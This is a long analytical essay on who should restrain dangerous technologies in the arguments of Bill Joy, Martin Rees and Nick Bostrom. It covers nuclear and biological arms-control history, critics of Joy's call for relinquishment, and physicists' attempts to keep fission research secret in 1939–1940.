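# Who should restrain dangerous technology? Scientists, scientific communities and states in the arguments of Bill Joy, Martin Rees and Nick Bostrom

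## Three writers and three answers to who should restrain technology

Since 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that new technologies, including genetic engineering, could let a small group or even one person cause a catastrophe on a scale that once took a government. They differ on who should be the agent of restraint, the person or body that is supposed to stop a dangerous technology from being developed or misused.

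For half a century the atomic bomb was the standard example of a dangerous technology. Governments built it in guarded laboratories from metals that almost nobody else could obtain, so people who wanted restraint appealed to governments. They drafted treaties and argued about inspection. Joy, Rees and Bostrom all return to that history, and each thinks the newer technologies will be harder to control.

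### The authors and their texts

Joy came to the subject from the computer industry. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he wrote the text editor vi and software that grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982 and was its chief scientist until 2003, according to Edge's *Bill Joy*. He made his case in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in the April issue of the technology magazine *Wired*. In this long, personal essay, Joy dates his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that humans would become robots or merge with them. He also discusses the physicists of Los Alamos, the Dalai Lama and his grandmother's views on antibiotics. More than two decades later, a writer in the newsletter Faster, Please! ranked the essay among the most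 famous articles *Wired* has published.

Rees is a Cambridge cosmologist. He was president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010 (CSaP, *Martin Rees*). He also held the honorary title of Astronomer Royal until he retired from it; the government announced his successor in *Astronomer Royal* (2025). His main text is a popular book of 2003, which he followed with years of lectures. He had wanted to call it *Our Final Century?*, but his British publisher deleted the question mark and the Americans changed the title to *Our Final Hour*, as he said in a lecture printed by the New Statesman (2014). Many people know the book for the claim in its prologue, reproduced by the bookseller eCampus, that the odds of our present civilization surviving the century are no better than even. Rees wrote the book before he led the Royal Society, so it was not a statement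 of that body's policy. In the 2014 lecture he still described himself as a "citizen scientist" speaking outside his expertise.

Bostrom, born in Sweden, was a professor at Oxford and directed the Future of Humanity Institute there from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. He now directs research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded, according to *Media resources and contact information*, a biographical page for journalists. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his article in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019, sets out the idea that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world acquires far stronger policing and global governance than it has. He argues through definitions and thought experiments.

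Bostrom's reference list contains neither Joy nor Rees, which is a reason not to read the three as stages of one debate. Their texts also differ in kind, which affects how much a reader can rely on a single sentence in each. Joy ends his essay at almost six in the morning, still looking for better answers. Bostrom, writing for a refereed journal, could work out what would follow if a hypothesis were true and leave open whether it is.

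### A shared worry about individuals

Joy called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought that genetics, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules) and robotics would enable individuals to cause terrible accidents and abuses without large facilities or rare raw materials. He added that the products of these fields, such as engineered organisms, might copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. His example of someone who might abuse such technologies was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's.

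Three years later Rees (2003) put the same thought in terms of political power in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, a newspaper article announcing his book. Ordinary citizens might gain a destructive capacity that had belonged to the few people in charge of the nuclear superpowers. Rees doubted that the world would ever reach the point where millions of people could each trigger doomsday, a situation he compared to a house of cards too tall to build. He expected a less extreme situation, and sooner, in which a great many people could each cause an event as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the day. He was as interested in mistakes as in malice, since a careless person with such powers is dangerous even without meaning harm.

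Bostrom argues that people vary so much that, for any act, however cruel or self-defeating, some small fraction of them would choose it. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and would not be deterred by any threat of punishment, which would be more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. Almost none of them can do much today. On this view, cities have survived mostly because they are hard to destroy, and a technology that made destroying them easy would put everyone at risk from people who are already willing to do it.

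How easy a weapon can be to make before it threatens civilization depends on how much damage one use does. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could release a germ that kills billions after a year's work, he thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years, because only one such team would have to succeed.

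The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and Bostrom offers no survey behind it. That some people would use such weapons is much better established: he points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological ones. The conjecture lies on the other side, in the claim that cheap and easy means of mass killing are there for someone to find. Bostrom regards this as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that the answer is no. (Individuals are also only part of his subject. He worries as well about states that might gain by striking first, and about harms that build up from the ordinary behaviour of millions.)

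### Why controlling nuclear materials is a poor model

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard and expensive to make. That gives governments a chokepoint, which is a supplier, material or facility that a dangerous activity needs and that few actors control. If governments guard these metals, what people know matters much less. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets of the hydrogen bomb over the legal objections of the Department of Energy. Yet in 2019 Bostrom wrote that only nine states had nuclear weapons and that no private group was thought ever to have had one.

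Joy noted other features that made nuclear weapons easier to control. Military work could be kept reasonably separate from commercial work and done in a few national laboratories. Bomb tests are hard to hide, and radioactivity is easy to detect. Little of this applies to genetics or nanotechnology. Companies pursue both for profit in many places, and the work is dual-use, meaning that the same methods can be used for good or harm. Joy remarked that an idea does not need to be mined or refined, and anyone can copy it.

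In *Dark Material*, a lecture he gave and published in 2006, Rees argued that millions of people would have access to the techniques for biological and computer attacks, and that they would not need the large special-purpose plants that nuclear weapons require. A *Sunday Times* journalist who interviewed him wrote, in a piece on the website of CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks, that somebody might make a new virus in a kitchen, where nobody could set off an atom bomb.

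As the extreme case, Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough for a nuclear explosion. There would have been no chokepoint for controlling access to the weapon. Officials could have tried to suppress the physics, confiscate the glass or watch anyone who might assemble the pieces, and Bostrom describes how bad each option would have been.

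Real biology is not that bad, or at least not yet. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order, so that customers would not own the machines. This would create a chokepoint of sorts, so the nuclear precedent is still of some use. But nuclear controls worked by keeping a rare substance away from people. Where the dangerous ingredient is knowledge plus ordinary equipment, someone has to influence what people look for, publish or do.

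### Abstaining, self-regulating and being compelled

There are broadly three ways to influence people's conduct, and drink-driving offers examples of each. A woman who leaves her car at the restaurant after three glasses of wine abstains. Her decision is voluntary and does not bind anyone else. In self-regulation, a group sets rules and applies them to its own members, as when the drivers of a taxi cooperative agree never to take a fare within ten hours of drinking and suspend any member who does. A police officer who stops cars and tests the drivers' breath uses compulsion, which applies whether or not the drivers agreed to the rule.

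In science the equivalents are a researcher who drops a project, a field that agrees on safety rules, and a law with inspectors and penalties. A voluntary moratorium is an agreed pause in a line of research with no legal force behind it. It resembles the taxi drivers' agreement, except that there may be nobody to suspend a researcher who breaks it. Joy uses "relinquishment" to mean deliberately giving up a technology or the pursuit of the knowledge behind it. A person acting alone, a profession or a state under treaty can all do this.

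Real arrangements usually combine more than one source of restraint. A medical council made up of doctors may be able to end a doctor's career only because a statute gives it that power, and scientists who have agreed on a rule sometimes ask a government to enforce it.

Keeping nine in ten drunk drivers off the road saves many lives. Joy, Rees and Bostrom all worry about technologies for which such partial success would be worth much less, because a single user could do the damage. A norm that ninety-nine in a hundred biologists respect might then do little more than delay the harm, unless the hundredth needs the others' help. The hundredth often does, which is one reason not to dismiss norms too quickly. Punishment has a similar weakness, since it comes after the harm and deters only people who care what happens to them. These technologies would need something like a lock that tests a driver's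 breath and keeps the engine from starting. Bostrom calls a state's version of this power preventive policing, meaning the ability to detect forbidden acts and stop them before anyone carries them out.

### Questions for every proposal

Asking only who should act is therefore too coarse. Two people can both answer "the state" when one means licensing laboratories and the other means requiring everyone to wear a camera around their neck. A longer list of questions makes the proposals easier to compare.

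1. Who does the restraining? It could be a single researcher, the editors of a journal, a company, a national government or some authority above governments.
2. Whom do they restrain? A code of conduct for university biologists does nothing about an amateur with a grudge.
3. What do they restrain: inquiry, access to materials, or conduct? In Bostrom's world of glass and batteries these would mean closing physics departments, seizing window panes and spying on households. The costs fall on quite different people.
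4. Do they act before a discovery or after it? Nobody can take back an idea once it is out, a point on which Joy and Bostrom agree. Acting early has its own price, though, because nobody can foresee what a line of research will be good for. Rees's example is the discoverer of X-rays, who was not looking for a way to see through flesh.
5. By what sanction? The penalty for refusing may be a bad conscience, a lost reputation, a withdrawn licence or prison, or the authorities may simply prevent the act.
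6. Over what territory? Rees argued in 2006 that if one country alone imposed regulations, its most dynamic researchers and companies would leave for a more permissive one, and he said that this was already happening in stem cell research.
7. How firmly does the author endorse the proposal? To recommend a measure is one thing, and to work out what it would take to be safe on a certain assumption is another. Quotation tends to blur the two.

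In his 2000 essay, Joy asked scientists to take an oath and also wanted inspectors. The usual summary of the three writers covers only who should do the restraining, and says that Joy relied on conscience, Rees on the scientific community and Bostrom on the state. In date order, these answers suggest a steady move from persuasion to force over nineteen years. That account needs checking against the texts, starting with Joy's essay.

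## Bill Joy in 2000: giving up technologies by treaty, inspection and oath

Joy's policy proposals rest on an argument by elimination. They take up only a few paragraphs near the end of his essay, which may be why so many readers missed them. The essay is easy to remember as a confession, because Joy describes the nights he spent writing software at Berkeley and says he would be morally obliged to stop such work if he came to believe it was making the world more dangerous.

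### From self-replication to relinquishment

Joy had worked on computer networks for twenty-five years and knew that a program that copies itself can, at worst, disable machines. He worried far more about things that could copy themselves outside computers. Someone might use genetic engineering to make what he called a "White Plague", after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively. Nanotechnology might produce "gray goo", tiny machines that multiply until they have destroyed the living world, a danger that Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate, had himself described. Joy also thought that computers might be powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030, and that a robot able to make evolved copies of itself would then be only a small step away.

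When a technology can replicate itself, the harm from one mistake or one person's malice can spread, and Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough to start it.

Joy also explained why nobody was slowing down, and he blamed the system far more than wicked individuals. Companies were developing the new technologies within what he called the "now-unchallenged system of global capitalism" and under its competitive pressures. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, had at least believed that they were racing a murderous enemy, but in 2000 there was no such enemy. Joy thought that habit, desire, the economic system and a competitive need to know were driving people on. He named an arms race over these technologies as perhaps the greatest risk, because such a race is so hard to end. If a company's chief scientist resigns on principle,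 the company hires another, and if it drops a profitable line of research, a competitor picks it up. If Joy's explanation is right, we should expect appeals to conscience to be too weak by themselves.

Joy first considered two alternatives to giving up dangerous technologies. One was to settle other planets, but he asked who would be responsible for the people left behind, and suspected that the settlers would take their problems with them. The other was defence. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would destroy dangerous replicators, like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that the shield might develop an autoimmune disorder and attack the biosphere itself. With much less argument, he extended his objection to genetics and robotics, where he thought defences would come too late and developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats. He concluded that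 the only realistic course was relinquishment, which he explicitly said meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

The strength of this kind of argument depends on how many alternatives it considers, and Joy considered few. A better vaccine factory or a laboratory that tests sewage for new viruses is very different from a swarm of nanomachines patrolling the biosphere, and Joy gave no reason why someone who distrusts the swarm should also reject the others. He was also vague about what people should give up. He wrote of "certain" technologies but never listed what he would ban. He cannot have wanted to end genetic engineering, because he agreed that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. But without a list, his critics were free to assume the worst, and an inspector would not have known what to look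 for.

### States, inspectors and scientists

Joy's model was President Richard Nixon's decision in 1969 that the United States would unilaterally renounce biological weapons. Joy's explanation was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research might have ended up arming rogue states and terrorists. He also pointed to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in which states had turned renunciation into international law. He hoped that states would go on to abolish nuclear weapons, or at least cut them to about 100 worldwide, and that success there would build "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies".

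Joy was much blunter about enforcement than his reputation suggests. Because companies everywhere would be working on genetics and nanotechnology, he wrote, governments would need to verify that the parties kept an agreement, through inspection or monitoring like that for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale". Inspectors would have to examine computer networks as well as buildings. Because they would see trade secrets, he suggested new legal protection for intellectual property so that firms would accept them. He admitted that people would lose some privacy and freedom of action, and he expected strong resistance. He also wrote that a ban is harder to verify the more the forbidden work looks like permitted work, which accounts for much of what has gone wrong since.

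Joy turned to scientists only after this. Verifying compliance would "also require" them to adopt a strong code of conduct, similar to the Hippocratic oath, and to have the courage to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. The oath would supplement inspection, because inspectors cannot be in every laboratory, while a technician who has sworn to speak up may already be there. Joy linked the oath to an appeal by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe called on all scientists to "cease and desist" from work on nuclear weapons and other weapons of potential mass destruction. In a 1997 letter to President Clinton, which Joy cites, Bethe also asked the government not to finance work on new designs for nuclear weapons.

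Many readers nonetheless thought Joy was relying on individual conscience alone. In *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper column announcing one of Joy's lectures, Dixon (2000) wrote of "voluntary relinquishment". In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) took Joy to be recommending that principled individuals refuse to work on dangerous technologies, and thought this was weak compared with the threat. In *Accelerating AI*, an essay against regulating artificial intelligence, the law professor McGinnis (2010) called the oath Joy's "principal idea" for carrying out relinquishment.

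They had some excuse, because Joy only sketches the institutional half of his proposal. He gives several paragraphs to the Dalai Lama's ethics of compassion and to his own sense of responsibility, but never says who would employ the inspectors or what would happen to a country that turned them away.

Still, Joy's own account of the atomic bomb shows why conscience alone could not have satisfied him. Fear that Hitler would get the bomb first had driven the project. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists at Los Alamos felt that perhaps they should stop, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued for continuing, and they did. Joy thinks the most likely reason was momentum, because the first test was close. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's explanation of why the United States dropped the bomb on Japan: "nobody had the courage or the foresight to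 say no." Even Bethe, who declined to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949, worked on it after war broke out in Korea.

### The plans of 1946 for controlling atomic energy

After the war, Oppenheimer and others tried to make an institution responsible for the problem. Joy draws on the historian Richard Rhodes to describe the episode briefly as a lost opportunity. It deserves more attention because it is probably the closest any government has come to proposing the kind of relinquishment Joy wanted.

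Early in 1946 the American government asked a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, for a plan to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired its board of consultants, on which Oppenheimer was the leading scientist. They began by rejecting a treaty in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they didn't, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations does much of what a bomb programme needs. Inspectors would have to guess at the intentions of the people running the plant, and the host governments would resent them for it.

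The consultants proposed instead to take the dangerous work away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines and run the plants that enriched uranium or produced plutonium. Nations and private bodies could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. Cheating would be much easier to recognize, because no nation would have a lawful reason to run an enrichment plant, and an inspector who found one in national hands would not need to establish its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants over many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would alarm the others well before it had any bombs. Rhodes, whom Joy quotes, says the group had found a way to prevent a secret arms race "without resorting to armed world government".

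President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch changed it to make punishment of violators certain and to prevent permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to escape it. In the version he presented in June 1946, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first outlaw and destroy the bombs and then discuss control. The Americans exploded two more bombs at Bikini that July, while the delegates were still negotiating. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

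Rhodes thinks that Baruch's sanctions doomed the plan, but that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it even without them. The second claim is hard to dispute, since Stalin had in August 1945 ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he was not going to let foreigners own Soviet mines.

The technical idea Joy could have taken from the episode is that inspectors do not have to judge motives if a dangerous activity is unlawful for everybody outside one common institution. But the idea depended on uranium, which was a chokepoint, and on a few very large plants with few other uses. To control bacteria in the same way, an authority would have to own every vessel in which someone could grow them, including breweries and much of the drug industry. The quarrel over who should disarm first did not depend on uranium, and would come up again in any treaty that asked rival states to give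 up something valuable.

### A biological treaty without inspectors

Joy put more weight on the biological precedent, but he wanted verification "similar to that for biological weapons", and no such system existed in 2000. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Perhaps Joy was thinking of the protocol that diplomats had been negotiating in Geneva since 1995, or of the chemical weapons treaty, which does have inspectors.

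The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official copies, and it cheated almost from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization whose institutes worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and foreign experts argued about the cause for years. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described his work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Joy mentions none of this, although he cites a lecture by Matthew Meselson, the biologist who led the team that traced the Sverdlovsk deaths to the plant.

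This history undermines what Joy called a "shining example of relinquishment". The American renunciation was real, but Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers thought had little military value, and he kept thousands of nuclear ones. His example did not restrain the Soviet Union. Pasechnik, however, is about the best evidence there is for Joy's oath. By talking, he did a great deal to settle a question that years of satellite pictures and spying had left open. But thousands of his colleagues had kept quiet for some fifteen years, many of them presumably because they believed they were defending their country, and Pasechnik himself talked only once he was safely abroad.

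By 2001 the diplomats in Geneva had a draft protocol of about two hundred pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits, and it set out a procedure for investigating suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Joy had foreseen the second objection fifteen months earlier, when he wrote that the critical issue would be to make openness acceptable in a world of proprietary information. The two objections are difficult to meet together, because visits thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose more secrets.

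American opposition lasted for more than two decades, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025), published on the disarmament website The Trench. President Trump seemed to reverse it in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised the convention's members to stop analysing the proposal's details and use the political opening.

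Fourteen months later, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty like the one Joy wanted for whole industries, had made little progress. In Geneva in February 2026, they agreed that a review conference in 2027 should set up a working group on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events (2026). They had trouble agreeing on a reference to "possible legally-binding measures", although a conference in 2022 had accepted the same words. In August, CBW Events (2026) reported that it was still unclear what the new group would discuss and whether anything it arranged could be binding. Five negotiating days were left, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). When the final session opened on 7 December, more than fifty years after the convention came into force, Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the delegates that it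 provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### Narrower limits and broader institutions

Kurzweil, who had first alarmed Joy, was also his most sympathetic critic. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real and said that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought them impossible. But he objected to giving up whole fields. Nanotechnology, he argued, results from every industry making things smaller, and so many separate projects contribute to it that nobody could cancel it without cancelling much else. He also argued that giving up whole fields would deny new treatments to people with cancer and drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

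Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. Nanotechnologists would agree not to build anything that can replicate in a natural environment. Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnologist, had suggested a "broadcast architecture", in which a replicating machine would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so that whoever ran the server could stop the copying. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

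Joy's word "certain" suggests that he would have accepted most of this. Bostrom, too, later rejected a general halt to technology. But Merkle's design does not address the nearest danger, which is biological. Kurzweil conceded that the design is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own genetic code. He took some comfort from computer viruses. He thought that defences had evolved along with them and had kept their damage to much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers and networks. But a software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, while a new vaccine takes months at best, and people die in the meantime. Kurzweil answered that societies would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. They probably would, but they might still be too late.

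Kurzweil wanted to ban less than Joy seemed to, but he was more coercive in one respect, because he explicitly called for police surveillance and Joy had not.

A harsher reply came from a founder of Extropy Institute, a group that favours the technological enhancement of human beings. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) argued that partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people and leave the power to the malicious. It also argued that billions of people would never agree to give up such benefits, and that forcing them would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". The American decision of 1969 partly answers the first argument, because the United States gave up its germ weapons while the Soviet Union was secretly building more, and no germ attack followed. But the United States could still deter the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons, which do not deter a person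 who has no country to lose.

McGinnis argued that no treaty to give up artificial intelligence research could be verified. Building a nuclear bomb requires relatively few technologies and a great deal of infrastructure, he wrote, yet nobody seemed able to dissuade Iran or North Korea from building one. Researchers might reach human-level AI by many routes, and they could work in a garage. He also concluded that if the United States gave up the research alone, worse governments would have more reason to pursue it.

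He thought the oath would fail for more ordinary reasons. Many scientists would refuse to swear it because they did not share Joy's forecasts. Governments would not let their scientists keep it where national defence was at stake, and private companies would offer others good money to ignore it. Even scientists who wanted to comply would struggle, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI in the long run.

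This objection is hard to answer if the oath stands alone, and both Bethe's change of mind over the hydrogen bomb and the silence at Biopreparat support it. It has less force against an oath that supplements inspection, because one person can expose a project, whereas stopping it by refusal requires nearly everyone with the necessary skill to refuse. But whistleblowers need protection, and the governments most likely to cheat are the least likely to provide it.

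The remark about garages is dated, because companies now train the most capable AI systems on huge numbers of specialized chips in very large data centres, where inspectors could count them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving current, safe applications available, with compliance verified by tracking such chips. Tracking would work only as long as dangerous systems need that much hardware. McGinnis's doubts about whether rival states would sign are as well founded as they were in 2010.

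John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid thought that Joy had overlooked society's influence on technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled 1950s predictions that every house would have its own nuclear power plant. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had all helped to slow nuclear power drastically. The same seemed to be happening to genetically modified crops, where public opposition had put a confident industry on the defensive within about a year. They wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial, and that Joy had done this when he moved from a self-copying molecule in a laboratory to a species of robots.

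They were right to doubt some of the steps in Joy's argument. He expected the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, within twenty years, but nobody has made one. They were less accurate about computers, writing that computer science was still about as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities or linguistic competence of a five-year-old, which nobody would write today.

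The social forces Brown and Duguid describe also work best on things that people sell. Consumers can boycott a seed but not a weapon that somebody is making in secret, and its maker will not mind bad publicity. In their longer reply of 2001, they added that laboratories compete and collaborate so closely that researchers are always watching one another's work. That may be true of ordinary university biology, but it did not stop Biopreparat and would not stop a poisoner working alone. They ended with a call for "radically new institutions", about which they gave no more detail than Joy had given about his inspectors. By then they had little left to disagree with Joy about, though they had overlooked that he too had asked for institutions.

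Their better objection, made almost in passing, was that an exaggerated fear of technology might lead people to treat civil liberties as an expendable luxury. They drew a parallel with the economist Thomas Malthus, who had wrongly predicted that population would outgrow the food supply. They blamed his error for helping to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. Joy accepted a loss of privacy but proposed no limit to it and no court where a person could contest it, and inspectors would remain even if his forecasts were wrong.

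### Joy's retreat from inspection

Joy had doubts about his remedy from the beginning. Shortly before the essay went on sale, he told the reporter John Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world. Markoff (2000) reported that Joy thought a technological species could survive its market-driven inventions, "but it's not a given".

Five years later Joy and Kurzweil wrote about a much narrower question. Scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the American health department had put its full genome in a public database, which the journal *Science* had made a condition of publishing the research. In *A recipe for destruction*, an opinion piece for the *New York Times*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the decision "extremely foolish". They argued that no responsible scientist would publish a precise design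 for an atomic bomb, and that publishing the genome was worse because the virus could kill far more people and could be made without plutonium. They suggested that scientists could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so deadly, and share the full sequence only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances.

Their longer-term proposals included "international agreements by scientific organizations" to limit such publications, in the wording the Foresight Institute reproduced at the time. They also wanted a discussion of what governments, scientists and industry should each do, and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

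This differs greatly from the essay of 2000. Restraint would now fall mainly to scientific bodies, which would restrict publication, as the physicist Leo Szilard had tried to do with fission research before the war. The research itself could continue, and the article does not mention inspectors. By calling for a vast defensive programme, Joy also gives up his earlier premise that defences would come too late and be as dangerous as the threats. Without that premise, relinquishment is no longer the only course left. However, a newspaper article about one genome is not a complete policy, and some of the change may be due to Kurzweil, who had believed in defences all along.

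By February 2006, Joy had joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. In a TED talk that month, he said that he had given up on a book about these dangers and was looking for inventions that might help. He warned against abandoning the rule of law to fight terrorists. He also wanted to use markets by making people who do dangerous things pay for the risk of catastrophe through insurance.

Joy had considered a similar idea in 2000. A footnote to his *Wired* essay cites David Forrest's analysis of what would happen if the law made nanotechnology developers strictly liable for any harm they caused. No developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so in theory nobody should ever begin developing the technology. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation to protect people, which he called "not a comforting thought".

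Joy asked governments to use less force in 2006 than he had in 2000, whereas the three writers taken together are supposed to have moved towards coercion. How much less depends on whether the law allows uninsured research. If the law forbids it, a line of research that insurers refuse to cover is banned, and somebody has to inspect laboratories to enforce the ban. If the law allows it, premiums will restrain careful companies but not someone like Kaczynski, who would not have bought insurance.

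## Four times scientists restrained themselves: fission, gene splicing, bird flu and mirror life

By 2005 Joy wanted scientific organizations to agree among themselves not to publish certain findings. Physicists had tried this in 1939, and biologists have tried something similar three times since. In each case, the people who asked for restraint had no legal power over the people they were asking.

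### Szilard and the secret of fission, 1939–1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. In 1935 he suggested to colleagues in Britain that they show sensitive results only to nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. They thought his reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money from his patents.

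News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard went to see Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, and proposed secrecy. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the work in Paris. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he proposed that English, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. But he also told Joliot to expect a cable if the Americans decided anything, and for weeks no cable came. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about fission without mentioning secrecy. The French team found the neutrons and published the result.

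Physicists at Columbia had the same result by mid-March and posted their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said he would accept the majority's view and asked the journal to wait.

Szilard's friends then worked out a plan that made some allowance for physicists' ambition. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the editors would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret but went along. A group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. John Tate,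 who edited the *Physical Review* and saw nearly every important American physics paper, was also part of the plan. Perhaps a dozen laboratories and a few editors had to agree, and by early April it was mainly the French who had yet to do so.

Joliot cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and then that he would publish. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, attributed the refusal to a paper that another American group had already submitted. Weart found that Joliot also believed in the international fellowship of science and needed to be first to raise money for nuclear power. Joliot also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years off, if it was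 possible at all. They were right about the only kind of bomb anyone then had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium.

After this refusal, Columbia released its papers too. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British scientist warned his government about it. Szilard had hoped to keep the idea from Germany, but within weeks of the refusal three German scientists had written to their own government about it.

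Szilard tried again in 1940. The American government had a uranium committee by then, but it left secrecy to the physicists, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that they censor themselves. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also wanted Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who had ruled on the dispute in 1939, asked him to keep the figure secret and he did. German physicists later mismeasured the same quantity, so they gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is probably the best case for scientific secrecy, although it holds only if the Germans would have trusted an American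 figure over their own.

In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium, because they had not realized it had anything to do with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, was already writing to journal editors, asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. He promised authors that papers he held back would eventually be published, with the original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, without any official taking part. Germany had recently overrun France, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

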